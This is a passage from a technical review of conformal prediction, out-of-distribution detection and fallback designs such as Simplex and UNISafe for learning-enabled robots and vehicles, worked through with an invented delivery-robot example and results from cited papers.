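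Mahrous and Di Pietro find a similar threshold for conformal prediction in general. They measure the strength of the feedback with a number L. Replacing one predictor with another shifts the data distribution by a total-variation distance of at most L times the distance between the predictors. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both the stated coverage and an informative prediction in every such environment. If L is below 1, a guarantee is possible but requires about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, which is 4 times as much for L = 0.5 and 100 times for L = 0.9.

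These are worst-case results, so a particular device with strong feedback may still have usable bounds. Mahrous and Di Pietro tested their theory on simulations and partly synthetic credit data, not on schedulers. The procedure they recommend would still suit the robot. Its developers would retrain until the system stops changing much, freeze the predictor, and only then record the calibration runs. Conditions may also drift for outside reasons at the same time. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) analyses this combination.

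MPORA shows how feedback can enter unnoticed. It imitated changing allocations by switching between recordings at random, but in operation an optimizer chooses each allocation. The jobs may therefore pass through states that were rare in the calibration data, and the coverage table can't show this.

### Adjusting the bound after each result

Adaptive conformal inference responds to misses as they occur, whatever caused them. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate α with a working level αₜ, which they update after every case:

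αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers the level, which widens the next bound, while a success raises the level slightly.

For the robot, with α = 5% and γ = 0.02, each miss lowers the level by 0.02 × 0.95 = 1.9 percentage points, and each success raises it by 0.1 percentage points. The rank formula gives the margin from the 199 calibration errors, with the current level in place of α.

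| Run | Level | Margin | Result | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 10 ms | Miss | 3.1% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 12 ms | Miss | 1.2% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 15 ms | Within the bound | 1.3% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 15 ms | Miss | −0.6% |
| 5 | −0.6% | Infinite | Within the bound | −0.5% |

With 199 calibration runs, the bound stays infinite until the level returns to 0.5%, which takes 11 runs, or 1.1 s. No clock speed passes the admission rule during that time, so the robot needs its fallback. If the fallback skips the detector, the level can't be updated because there is no run time to measure. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) needs extra assumptions to guarantee long-run coverage when some outcomes are missing.

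The update rule limits the total number of misses. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005. If the level starts at 5%, it can never fall below −0.5%, because once it drops below zero the bound becomes infinite and can't be missed. The level can therefore fall by at most 5.5 points, and each miss beyond the expected 5% lowers it by 0.5 points. So over any number of runs, and without any assumption about the data, the number of misses exceeds 5% of the runs by at most 11.

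Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on daily stock volatility with a target coverage of 90%. They show four of twelve stocks, chosen because a fixed level clearly failed on them. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, coverage with the fixed level fell during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage over two-year windows varied no more than it would have by chance if every day had a 10% probability of a miss.

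### Scheduling urgent radio traffic

*Guaranteed Dynamic Scheduling of Ultra-Reliable Low-Latency Traffic via Conformal Prediction* (Cohen, Park and colleagues, 2023) applied the same update to a scheduler for a mobile-phone base station. The station divides time into frames of 12 slots. Before each frame, it reserves some slots for urgent packets and leaves the rest for ordinary traffic, without knowing when urgent packets will arrive. A frame succeeds only if every urgent packet gets a slot within the permitted delay.

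A predictor gives a probability for each possible pattern of arrivals. The simple scheduler uses these probabilities as given and reserves enough slots for patterns whose probabilities add up to 90%. The conformal scheduler adjusts that percentage after every frame, depending on whether the frame succeeded.

In simulations, the simple scheduler succeeded in only 82% of frames when its predictor underestimated how much the traffic changed. When the predictor overestimated the changes, 98% of frames succeeded, but 45% of the slots were left for ordinary traffic. In that case, the conformal scheduler brought success down to the 90% target and left 66% of the slots for ordinary traffic. With a 99% target, it also ended close to the target after 4,000 frames, whether the predictor was too optimistic or too cautious.

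The method depends on the radio devices reporting every failed packet. It guarantees the share of successful frames over a long period, and a target of 90% or 99% is low for traffic that the paper calls ultra-reliable. The simulated traffic followed the same type of model that the predictor assumed, with different parameters, so the experiment did not test abrupt changes of another kind.

### A correct average with long runs of failures

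*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls coverage over a long period a "weaker guarantee" than a stated probability for each case. A 5% miss rate allows the robot 1,800 misses an hour, and all of them could occur during three minutes in a crowd.

Keeping the long-run average very close to its target can make individual bounds less reliable. If each of 10,000 independent runs has a miss probability of exactly 5%, the number of misses typically differs from 500 by about 22 through chance alone. A method that must keep the total closer to 500 has to widen or narrow its bounds in response to chance. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that this loss of reliability appears once the permitted difference grows more slowly than the square root of the number of runs. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size is in this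 range, so its coverage keeps fluctuating even when the data are stable. Smaller steps reduce the fluctuations but make the method slower to respond to a real change.

Adaptation can also lead to a cluster of misses. Suppose the robot spends a night in an empty building, where run times hardly vary. With a step size of 0.005, successes gradually raise the level from 5% to 40%, and the margin shrinks until about one run in 20 exceeds its bound. Run times then jump when a crowd arrives in the morning. Each miss lowers the level by only 0.475 points, so up to 84 runs in a row can exceed their bounds before the bound becomes infinite. The total is still within the limit of 11 extra misses because the night had about 70 fewer misses than a 5% rate would give. But the cluster lasts 8.4 s, long enough for the robot to travel more than 8 m at 1 m/s.

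## How can a device recognise unfamiliar inputs, and what does an alarm tell it?

A device can score each input by how much it differs from the training data and raise an alarm when the score is unusually high. A threshold set using calibration data keeps false alarms near a chosen rate, but it does not determine how many unfamiliar inputs the device catches. An alarm also does not prove that the prediction is wrong or that anyone is in danger.

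### Ways to score unfamiliarity

The simplest method checks each feature against its range in the recorded data. Suppose the robot's developers recorded detector runs at chip temperatures of 30 to 75 °C and with up to 12 people in view (invented figures, like all those for the robot). The robot then raises an alarm at 80 °C or with 40 people in view. This check takes little computation, and its alarms are easy to explain. But it looks at each feature separately, so it accepts 75 °C with 12 people even if no recorded run combined the two. It also helps little with images, because almost any pixel value occurs somewhere in the training set.

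Distance to the nearest training cases does increase for unusual combinations. Computing it is slow for images, and the device has to store the training set. In *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022), comparing one camera image with 8,160 training images took about 2 s, but a new image arrived every 50 ms. A faster method trains a network to map all training images close to one central point, then scores a new image by its distance from that point.

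An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. After training on familiar images, it should rebuild similar ones well and others badly. The reconstruction error, which is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image, can therefore serve as a score for how unfamiliar an image is. The score can also rise because of details that don't matter for the task. In one of Cai and Koutsoukos's simulated drives, it rose in familiar conditions because the autoencoder failed to rebuild a speed-limit sign.

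A classifier's own confidence is another possible score. The classifier gives each class a number and converts these numbers into probabilities, and a low top probability suggests an unfamiliar input. However, the conversion keeps only the differences between the numbers and discards their overall level. Outputs of 10 and 5 for two classes give probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%, and so do outputs of 2 and −3. An energy score keeps the overall level. It is −ln(e¹⁰ + e⁵) = −10.0 in the first case and −ln(e² + e⁻³) = −2.0 in the second, and the second input's higher energy suggests that it is less familiar. Hodge and colleagues note that models trained specifically as energy functions are difficult to train effectively.

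For a timing model, which outputs a number instead of a class, developers can use disagreement within an ensemble to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Five copies of the model might predict 43, 44, 44, 44 and 45 ms for a corridor, but 38, 41, 47, 52 and 60 ms for a trade fair. However, copies trained on the same recordings can agree on a wrong forecast.

Confidence-based scores reuse the main model, which saves computation but makes the detector's performance depend on that model. Hodge and colleagues contrast such designs with separate detectors, which provide an independent check but add another component to build and verify.

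### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Conformal anomaly detection turns any of these scores into a p-value by comparing it with the scores of held-out familiar cases:

p = (number of calibration scores at least as high + 1) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of calibration cases. Suppose the robot's developers have scored 199 held-out images, and a new image scores higher than all but three of them. Its p-value is 4/200, or 2%. If the robot raises an alarm at 5% or below, this image triggers one.

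If the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, the probability of a false alarm is 10/200, or 5%, by the same argument as for the run-time margin.

The argument concerns only familiar images. A detector that ignored the image and used a random number as its score would still raise false alarms on 5% of familiar images, but it would catch only 5% of unfamiliar ones.

A better score can raise the detection rate, but no method can guarantee a high rate for every kind of unfamiliar input, because the training data contain only familiar cases and any useful detector has to accept some inputs. Developers who want a guarantee therefore have to assume something about the unfamiliar inputs, for example that a model trained on familiar data will reconstruct them badly.

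Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data sets another limit. For any detector that judges one frame at a time,

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + total-variation distance.

In the earlier example, the robot moves to a building where half the scenes are crowded instead of a tenth. The distance is 0.4, so a detector with 5% false alarms can flag at most 45% of frames in the new building. The true limit is lower. If crowded scenes look alike in both buildings, the best detector flags half of them, which is 5% of frames in the old building and 25% in the new one. Each frame looks familiar by itself because only the proportions have changed. Over 100 independent frames, though, the detector would raise about 25 alarms instead of 5, which is an easy difference to notice.

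### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar frames with 5% false alarms. A million frames then divide as follows:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar frames | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar frames | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are real, or about one in 500. At ten frames a second, the robot would raise about 1,800 false alarms an hour and three or four real ones.

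An alarm makes an unfamiliar frame 19 times as likely as before, but this only raises the probability from about 0.01% to 0.2%. Catching every unfamiliar frame would barely change this. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration images, so the developers would need about 10,000 images.

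### Evidence from several frames

Unfamiliar conditions usually last for many frames, so a detector can collect several low p-values before it raises an alarm. One way to combine them resembles a series of fair bets. The detector starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each frame by

ε p^(ε − 1),

where p is the frame's p-value and ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. For ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p, which exceeds 1 only if p is below 0.25.

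| Sequence | p-values | Factors | Final stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.64, 0.04, 0.25, 0.81 | 0.63, 2.5, 1, 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Trade fair | 0.04, 0.01, 0.04, 0.01 | 2.5, 5, 2.5, 5 | 156 |

A single-frame detector with a 5% threshold would have raised a false alarm in the corridor at the second frame.

If p-values on familiar data are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 1, so the stake stays the same on average. Statisticians call such a stake a martingale. The probability that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

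In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos, in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied this idea to camera images from a simulated car. Instead of choosing one value of ε, they averaged the stake over all values from 0 to 1. They built two detectors:

- The autoencoder detector draws several slightly different reconstructions of each image and computes a p-value for each. It adds the logarithm of the combined stake to a running total, subtracts a fixed allowance, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.
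- The window detector uses the distance from a central point as its score and combines the p-values of the most recent frames.

In Cai and Koutsoukos's simulation, a car approached a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 m away. A network estimated the distance from images, and a controller braked. The network and both detectors were trained with rain settings from 0 to 20 on the simulator's scale of 100. The rain stayed in this range in 108 of the 200 test drives and rose above it in the other 92. On one rainy drive, the distance error reached almost 11 m, compared with an average of 0.56 m in tests under familiar conditions, and the car hit the stopped vehicle.

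With ten reconstructions per image, the autoencoder detector raised no false alarms and missed none of the rainy drives. Its alarms came on average 0.93 s after the rain setting passed 20. The window detector, with 20 frames, did equally well and took 0.66 s. A car at 95 km/h travels about 25 m and 18 m in these times, although the rain increased gradually and at first hardly affected the distance estimate. The 108 familiar drives lasted about 7 s each, less than 13 minutes in total, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14 an hour.

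Cai and Koutsoukos chose the alarm thresholds by searching for settings that gave a short delay and few false alarms. The martingale theory would have given much lower thresholds. At one setting of the window detector, an alarm required the logarithm of the stake to exceed 16, a stake of about 9 million. With independent p-values, this threshold should cause at most one false alarm in 9 million frames. The detector raised one false alarm during the 108 familiar drives, which total about 15,000 frames.

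The likely reason is that successive frames show nearly the same scene, so one odd object can produce many low p-values. The autoencoder detector has a similar problem. The 2020 paper treats the p-values of the reconstructions as independent, but Cai and Koutsoukos reject that assumption in the 2022 version because all the reconstructions come from the same image. If the autoencoder can't reconstruct a traffic sign, all ten p-values are low.

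Keeping a running total of the evidence helped, even without the guarantee. Before this step, the autoencoder detector's values for familiar and rainy frames overlapped by about 32%, which would have caused many false alarms.

The 2022 paper also tests the detectors on real recordings from a Ford research car. The training images came from a cloudy drive on freeways, overpasses and bridges, and the unfamiliar images came from a sunny drive through residential streets. The detectors raised no false alarms in 50 familiar 20-second episodes, and at each setting they missed at most one of 50 unfamiliar episodes. Both the weather and the type of road had changed, so the detectors might not react to either change alone.

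Cai and Koutsoukos shuffled the images from the cloudy drive before dividing them into training and calibration sets, so almost identical neighbouring frames could end up in both. The calibration images therefore score better than images from a new drive in the same conditions would, so false alarms may be more common on such a drive.

### OmniPilot: intervals outside the measured range

*OmniPilot* (Balamurugan and Bush, 2026) shows how much the split between training and calibration data can matter in a run-time predictor for data centres. The system recommends which graphics chips to use for a large language model, how many, and with what numerical precision. It is not an embedded system, but like the robot it has to predict performance before a job starts. It uses conformalized quantile regression to attach 80% intervals to its forecasts.

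When calibrated on randomly chosen runs, the intervals covered only 64% of cases for throughput, and 69% for both memory use and the delay before the first output. Many runs shared a workload, meaning the same language model, input lengths and number of simultaneous requests. The calibration runs therefore closely resembled runs in the training data, so the errors measured on them were too small.

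Balamurugan and Bush then calibrated on whole workloads that the predictor had not seen. Coverage rose to 80 or 81%, with intervals 4 to 12% wider. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because coverage was measured on the same errors that set the widths. In a stricter check with separate workloads, grouped calibration gave coverage of 80 to 84%, but the intervals were 34 to 51% wider than with random calibration.

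Grouping does not help with workloads outside the recorded range. Balamurugan and Bush tested five such workloads, with a new family of language models, unusually long inputs or unusually many simultaneous requests. The throughput error rose from about 6% to between 24 and 46%, and none of the five intervals contained the actual value. If true coverage were 80%, all five intervals would miss in about one in 3,000 such tests.

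Interval width did not reliably reveal unfamiliar inputs. For the new model family, the interval spanned 34% of the forecast, narrower than the 44% average among familiar cases that OmniPilot rated as high-confidence.

OmniPilot therefore checks seven features against their recorded ranges. If any feature lies outside its range, the system marks the forecast as low-confidence and falls back on fixed rules. The check flagged all five workloads. Balamurugan and Bush acknowledge that five cases illustrate the problem but cannot show how often it occurs.

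Adding the new measurements to the training data later raised the accepted limits to inputs of 32,768 tokens (word fragments) and 2,000 simultaneous requests. A request at both limits would pass both checks, even though the five test workloads had reached the two extremes only separately. Range checks can miss unfamiliar combinations like this one, and a few extreme recordings in the training data are enough to cause the problem.

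### Unfamiliar, wrong or dangerous

Hodge and colleagues use traffic-sign examples to distinguish three kinds of input on which a model can fail: those outside the operational design domain (ODD), those inside it but missing from the data, and those in the data but badly learned. Each kind needs a different check.

| Where the input lies | Example for the robot | What could find it |
|---|---|---|
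| Outside the ODD | An outdoor ramp, for a robot specified for indoor corridors | A check against the written limits, such as a map or a light sensor |
| Inside the ODD, missing from the data | A glass wall in a corridor | An unfamiliarity score, if it reacts to glass |
| Inside the data, badly learned | A grey box on a grey carpet, common in the training images but often overlooked | Tests on labelled images, or a second model trained to predict the detector's errors |

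An unfamiliarity score is little help with the grey box because the image closely resembles the training data, and a low score could give false reassurance. Confidence scores may react to such cases, but they mix unfamiliarity with the risk of misclassifying a familiar input. Hodge and colleagues describe a comparison of 20 detection algorithms trained on data with unreliable labels. Many could not separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier got wrong.

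A check on the inputs also misses what Hodge and colleagues call concept shift, where the inputs keep the same distribution but the correct answers change. For example, after a software update, the robot's obstacle detector might take 10 ms longer on every image. The images and temperatures would look as familiar as before, but every run-time forecast would be too low. The robot could discover this only by comparing its forecasts with actual run times.

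A model may also handle an unfamiliar input well. When Balamurugan and Bush trained their system, OmniPilot, with one family of language models left out at a time, its average error ranged from 11% to 126%, depending on the family. Even within the recorded data, OmniPilot's confidence labels did not match the size of its errors. It abstained on eight forecasts with an average error of 39%, but rated 52 forecasts with an average error of 146% as medium-confidence.

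A wrong prediction may also be harmless. In four of the five failures outside OmniPilot's range, the system ran faster than forecast. In those cases, a scheduler with a deadline would have wasted capacity but still met it.

In their 2020 experiments, Cai and Koutsoukos found that unfamiliar inputs were not always dangerous. They ran 105 simulated drives in which black lines painted on the road were meant to mislead a steering network. Their method flagged all 105, but the car crashed in only 69. They leave open whether a detector could tell the dangerous cases from the harmless ones using the images alone.

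### Predicting danger directly

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting safety violations instead of detecting unfamiliar inputs. The monitor takes a vehicle's positions, speeds and headings over the last five time steps and predicts them for the next five. It then computes a robustness value, which is the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle minus the required distance. If the closest predicted approach is 0.9 m and the vehicle must keep 0.3 m away, the value is 0.6 m.

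The monitor raises an alarm if the robustness value is below a safety margin. Adaptive conformal inference, described in the previous section, sets this margin from recent errors. Lin and colleagues also save trajectories with large errors, group similar ones and train an extra predictor for each group. During operation, the monitor uses the predictor whose training data best match the current trajectory.

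The monitor was tested in two simulations. In the first, a small racing car drove through a hallway under unfamiliar conditions, with either missing laser rays or added noise in its distance sensor. In the second, a car trained with only one other vehicle shared a two-lane track with up to five. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that a violation followed. Warning time can be at most five steps.

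| Condition | Method | Recall | Precision | Warning (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five laser rays missing | Forecast alone | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
| Five laser rays missing | Adaptive margin | 56% | 92% | 3.1 |
| Five laser rays missing | Adaptive margin and retraining | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |
| Strong sensor noise | Forecast alone | 79% | 97% | 4.0 |
| Strong sensor noise | Adaptive margin | 96% | 61% | 4.8 |
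| Strong sensor noise | Adaptive margin and retraining | 98% | 79% | 4.9 |
| Five other vehicles | Forecast alone | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |
| Five other vehicles | Adaptive margin | 97% | 54% | 4.9 |
| Five other vehicles | Adaptive margin and retraining | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

The complete method predicted at least 94% of violations in all three conditions, usually almost five steps ahead. Between a fifth and two fifths of its alarms were false, whereas only one alarm in 500 is real in the base-rate example. This difference is not evidence that one kind of detector is better, because violations were probably much more common in these simulations than unfamiliar frames are in that example.

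With five rays missing, the adaptive margin alone raised recall only from 48% to 56%, the same as an ordinary conformal margin achieved. Nearly all of the improvement came from retraining, which needs trajectories from the unfamiliar condition. For the missing rays, Lin and colleagues gave 80% of the weight in retraining to drives that ended in a crash. A simulated car can crash as often as necessary, but a real robot would have to encounter the new condition, and probably crash in it, before its monitor became reliable.

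Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor receives the map, the vehicle's state and the positions of all obstacles without error. The missing rays and the noise affected only the steering controller. The robot in front of a glass wall has no such separate source of information. If its camera doesn't show the wall, the monitor measures the distance to whatever lies behind the glass and raises no alarm.

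### Does OOD detection answer the wrong question?

Lin and colleagues argue that designers want to prevent accidents, and that unfamiliar inputs need not cause any. Their main example is a simulated cart that balances a pole. They trained a small network to control it, then changed the gravity and the length and mass of the pole. In many settings, the resulting movements were very unlikely given the training data, yet the cart stayed within its safety limits. The controller coped with changes in the pole's mass but tended to do worse as gravity increased. An alarm based on unfamiliarity would have stopped the cart in many cases where it was safe.

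This is a good argument against treating every alarm as a danger, but unfamiliarity still matters to a device that relies on stated probabilities. In an unfamiliar scene, the robot's 95% bound on run time may still hold, but nothing supports the 95% figure any more. OmniPilot's five failed intervals show what can happen when a system relies on such a figure for inputs outside its data. Even if the five forecasts had been accurate, the calibration data would have given no reason to expect that.

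Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by using the long-run guarantee of adaptive conformal inference, which holds for any data. With their settings and a target of 90%, average coverage over a drive of 200 steps is guaranteed to be at least 79.5%, and this guaranteed minimum approaches 90% only over much longer periods. The margin also widens only after errors, and each error reaches the monitor five steps late. The method suits conditions that last for a while and cause small errors at first, such as gradually increasing noise. It gives little protection against a glass wall, because the first error may be the collision.

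A device can use both a safety monitor to estimate whether harm is near and an unfamiliarity score to check whether the calibration data apply to that estimate. The robot could compute the score for the safety monitor's inputs as well as the obstacle detector's.

A bound can still be reliable after an alarm, because a threshold set to flag 5% of familiar inputs would flag about 500 of 10,000 familiar recordings. The developers can measure how often the run-time bound holds for those 500. If it holds for 95% of them, a score in that range is no reason by itself to distrust the bound. If an input scores higher than all 10,000 recordings, the developers have no measured coverage for comparable inputs.

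## What should the system do when it cannot trust a prediction?

A device that cannot trust a prediction should switch to a behaviour that does not depend on it, early enough for that behaviour to work. Hodge and colleagues want developers to plan this before release. The plan should define the immediate response to an alert, how to assess the alert's impact and how to correct its cause.

### The range of fallbacks

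For the robot (whose figures and situations are still invented), the main options are:

| Response | Where it helps | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wider margin | Run times vary more than usual | No clock speed meets the deadline with the wider margin |
| Higher clock speed | The detector may finish late | The chip is too hot, or the detector overlooks an obstacle |
| Simpler algorithm | The full detector is too slow or unreliable | Both algorithms use the same misleading image |
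| Slower movement | An obstacle may be closer than reported | A forklift is approaching from behind |
| Handover to a person | The robot has stopped or has time to wait | Nobody answers in time |
| Safe stop | The robot can stand still without danger | It blocks a fire exit |

Moving more slowly helps with both late results and missed obstacles, because the robot has more time to react and needs less distance to brake. Halving its speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter.

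### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture lets a learned controller run a system only while a simpler, verified controller could still take over and keep it safe. A safety monitor checks the system's state and selects which controller to use. Engineers developed the architecture in the 1990s to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment.

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) built two such systems. The first balances a pole upright on the end of a rotating arm. Its state x consists of two angles and two speeds. The safe controller can bring the pole back to rest from some states, but from others the pole falls whatever this controller does.

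The exact boundary between these states is unknown, so Nesti and colleagues approximate the recoverable region with an ellipsoid that should lie inside it:

xᵀPx < 1,

where P is a matrix chosen to make the ellipsoid as large as possible. The value of xᵀPx is 0 when the pole is upright and still, and it rises towards 1 as the state nears the edge of the ellipsoid. When it reaches 1, the safe controller takes over.

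This check doesn't depend on the neural network's confidence or on whether an input is familiar. Nesti and colleagues mention uncertainty estimates and OOD detection as possible extra triggers, but leave them to later work. Such a trigger could make the system switch earlier, but it should not replace the check on the state, because a confident network can still push the pole too far.

One bad command could also carry the pole from inside the ellipsoid to an unrecoverable state before the next check. To prevent this, the monitor would have to check the predicted next state instead of the current one. Nesti and colleagues left this out because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable region. They never saw the problem in their experiments. In simulations that varied the pendulum's parameters by 5%, they found no unrecoverable state on the ellipsoid's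 boundary, though they note that sampling can't give an absolute guarantee.

Both controllers run on one chip. A hypervisor, which divides a computer into isolated virtual machines, gives three processor cores to Linux and the neural network, and one to the monitor and the safe controller. An overload in Linux therefore cannot take processor time from the safe controller. The monitor also checks whether the network has delivered a fresh command, so a missed deadline can trigger the fallback too. Mixed-criticality scheduling similarly falls back on a guaranteed time budget when an optimistic one proves too short.

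The network needs this protection because its commands are due every 4 ms, and the slowest of 10,000 measured round trips took 3.976 ms. That leaves 0.024 ms to spare, and a slower round trip could still occur.

### Is there enough time to stop?

A fallback works only if

detection time + switching time + manoeuvre time < time until harm.

Suppose the robot approaches a glass wall, and its unfamiliarity score starts to rise when the wall is 1.5 m away. A new image arrives every 100 ms, and processing takes up to 50 ms. If the monitor waits for five suspicious images in a row, detection takes up to 5 × 100 + 50 = 550 ms. Switching takes another 50 ms, and the brakes then slow the robot by 2 m/s every second.

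At 1 m/s, the robot would reach the glass in 1.5 s. Detection, switching and braking take 0.55 + 0.05 + 0.5 = 1.1 s, so it stops in time. At 2 m/s, it would reach the glass in 0.75 s but needs 0.55 + 0.05 + 1 = 1.6 s to stop, so it hits the glass.

This comparison is slightly too strict, because braking also delays the collision. Distances give the exact answer. If v is the speed, t the time for detection and switching, and a the deceleration, the robot needs

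vt + v²/(2a).

| Speed | Images before the alarm | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 5 | 0.60 m | 0.25 m | 0.85 m |
| 2 m/s | 5 | 1.20 m | 1.00 m | 2.20 m |
| 2 m/s | 1 | 0.40 m | 1.00 m | 1.40 m |

If the alarm requires five images, the robot can stop within 1.5 m only if it drives at about 1.5 m/s or less. Requiring only one image would allow 2 m/s, but every single-image false alarm would then stop the robot.

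A graded response avoids much of this conflict. The robot can start braking after the first suspicious image and release the brakes if the next image looks normal. A false alarm on a single image slows the robot by about 0.2 m/s. If all five images are suspicious, the robot has been braking since the first one and stops within 1.4 m.

These calculations need worst-case times and the weakest braking that can occur. If 50 ms is only a 95% bound on the processing time, the actual stopping distance can exceed the calculated one. The 1.5 m figure is the least reliable, because it assumes that the score reacts to glass.

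### Separate thresholds for leaving and returning

With a single threshold, a system near the limit can switch back and forth between modes many times a second. Suppose the robot's run-time forecasts are valid up to a chip temperature of 75 °C. Above that, the robot slows down and runs its detector less often, which cools the chip. If it returned to normal at 74 °C, the chip would heat up again and the cycle would repeat. Waiting until the chip cools to 65 °C prevents this, but the robot spends longer in the slow mode.

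Nesti and colleagues use the same principle for the pendulum. The safe controller takes over when xᵀPx reaches 1, and the network resumes control only when xᵀPx falls below 0.1, a threshold they chose by experiment. In a recorded test, someone pushed the pendulum, the safe controller brought it back near the upright position, and the network then resumed control.

A low score doesn't always mean that the cause has gone. A robot that has stopped in front of a glass wall may get normal scores as soon as it turns its camera, then turn back and face the same wall. In such cases the system can require a person's approval before it resumes.

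### A rover with three safety zones

Nesti and colleagues' second system is a small rover that drives through a corridor about 20 m long. A neural network steers it using distances from a laser scanner. They did not have simple equations for every danger in a corridor, so they defined three zones by the distance to the nearest obstacle. The speed limit is 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle zone. The rover stops in the inner zone, and an operator has to acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again.

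The team tested the zones in three ways:

- They drove the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s. The zones slowed it in time.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The stop command followed within one 100 ms scanning period, in which a rover at 1 m/s travels 10 cm before it starts to brake.
- They doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The rover began to weave, and the zones limited its speed several times, but it finished the course without a safety stop.

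These tests show that the mechanism works, but the paper does not report how many runs were made, so readers cannot estimate a failure rate. The side zones are also smaller than braking from top speed would require, because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. Nesti and colleagues justify the smaller zones by the network's normal speed limit of 1 m/s, which the simulated attack raised to 2 m/s.

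### Treating uncertain futures as failures

Safety zones work when a distance measurement is enough to define danger, but such a rule is harder to write for a robot arm that pulls a block out of a stack. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) use a learned model to predict the danger instead.

UNISafe starts with a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how these numbers change after each action. A second network estimates the smallest margin the robot will have from failure, even if it acts as safely as possible from then on. Before each action, UNISafe predicts the next state and estimates this margin for it. If the margin is too small, UNISafe replaces the action with the one it rates safest.

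The world model can be wrong about situations missing from its training data. In one simulation, the training data had no examples of a car entering a dangerous area. The model predicted that a car making this move would jump out of the area to a safe place, so a filter relying on that prediction would have allowed the move.

UNISafe therefore measures the disagreement within an ensemble of predictors. It computes the safety margin as

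min(ℓ, κ(ε − u)),

where ℓ is the predicted margin to a known failure, u the disagreement, ε a threshold and κ a positive constant. If u exceeds ε, the margin is negative and the filter treats the predicted future as a failure, however safe it looks. The filter learns to avoid actions that lead to such futures, so it can steer away several steps before the robot reaches one.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε by conformal prediction on whole recorded trajectories. In the simulated car, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones, although no unsafe state had appeared in training. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced recognition of unsafe states to 43%, and lowering it by 0.3 reduced recognition of safe states to 85%.

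In a second simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Seo and colleagues tested each method from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Method | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Filter for known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
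| UNISafe, counting noise as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Treating uncertain futures as failures cut the failure rate from 30% to 20%. The last variant, which also reacts to ordinary randomness in the task, failed slightly less often, though the difference could be due to chance, and left more than three times as many tasks unfinished.

The team also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm pulling blocks from a Jenga tower. They replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, and fewer failed with UNISafe than with the filter for known failures.

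UNISafe learns its fallback from the same world model whose predictions are in doubt, whereas a Simplex system has a verified fallback. A 20% failure rate would also be unacceptable for most machines. Seo and colleagues state that their statistical guarantee covers only one component. Like other conformal thresholds set on familiar data, ε limits false alarms but not missed dangers.

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) calibrate the rate of missed dangers instead. A person watches a robot and stops each run that becomes unsafe. The system records the state at that moment and later raises an alarm whenever the robot comes close to a recorded state. Conformal prediction sets the distance that triggers the alarm, so that at most a chosen share of unsafe runs passes without a warning.

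On a quadcopter, a failure alarm can trigger a backup mode that steers towards states from earlier safe flights. The person supervising the training runs has to stop them early enough for the warning to leave time to act, because a warning at the moment of the crash would still meet the alarm's guarantee. The guarantee covers only failures of the original controller, and the backup mode may lead the quadcopter into failures that nobody has labelled.

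### What a monitor cannot see

A monitor cannot react to a danger that its sensors don't measure. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this with a robot arm and two cooking tasks.

In the first task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72 °C. An ordinary camera shows melting but not temperature. A safety filter with both an ordinary and an infrared camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while a filter with only the ordinary camera failed to lift it in 85% of them.

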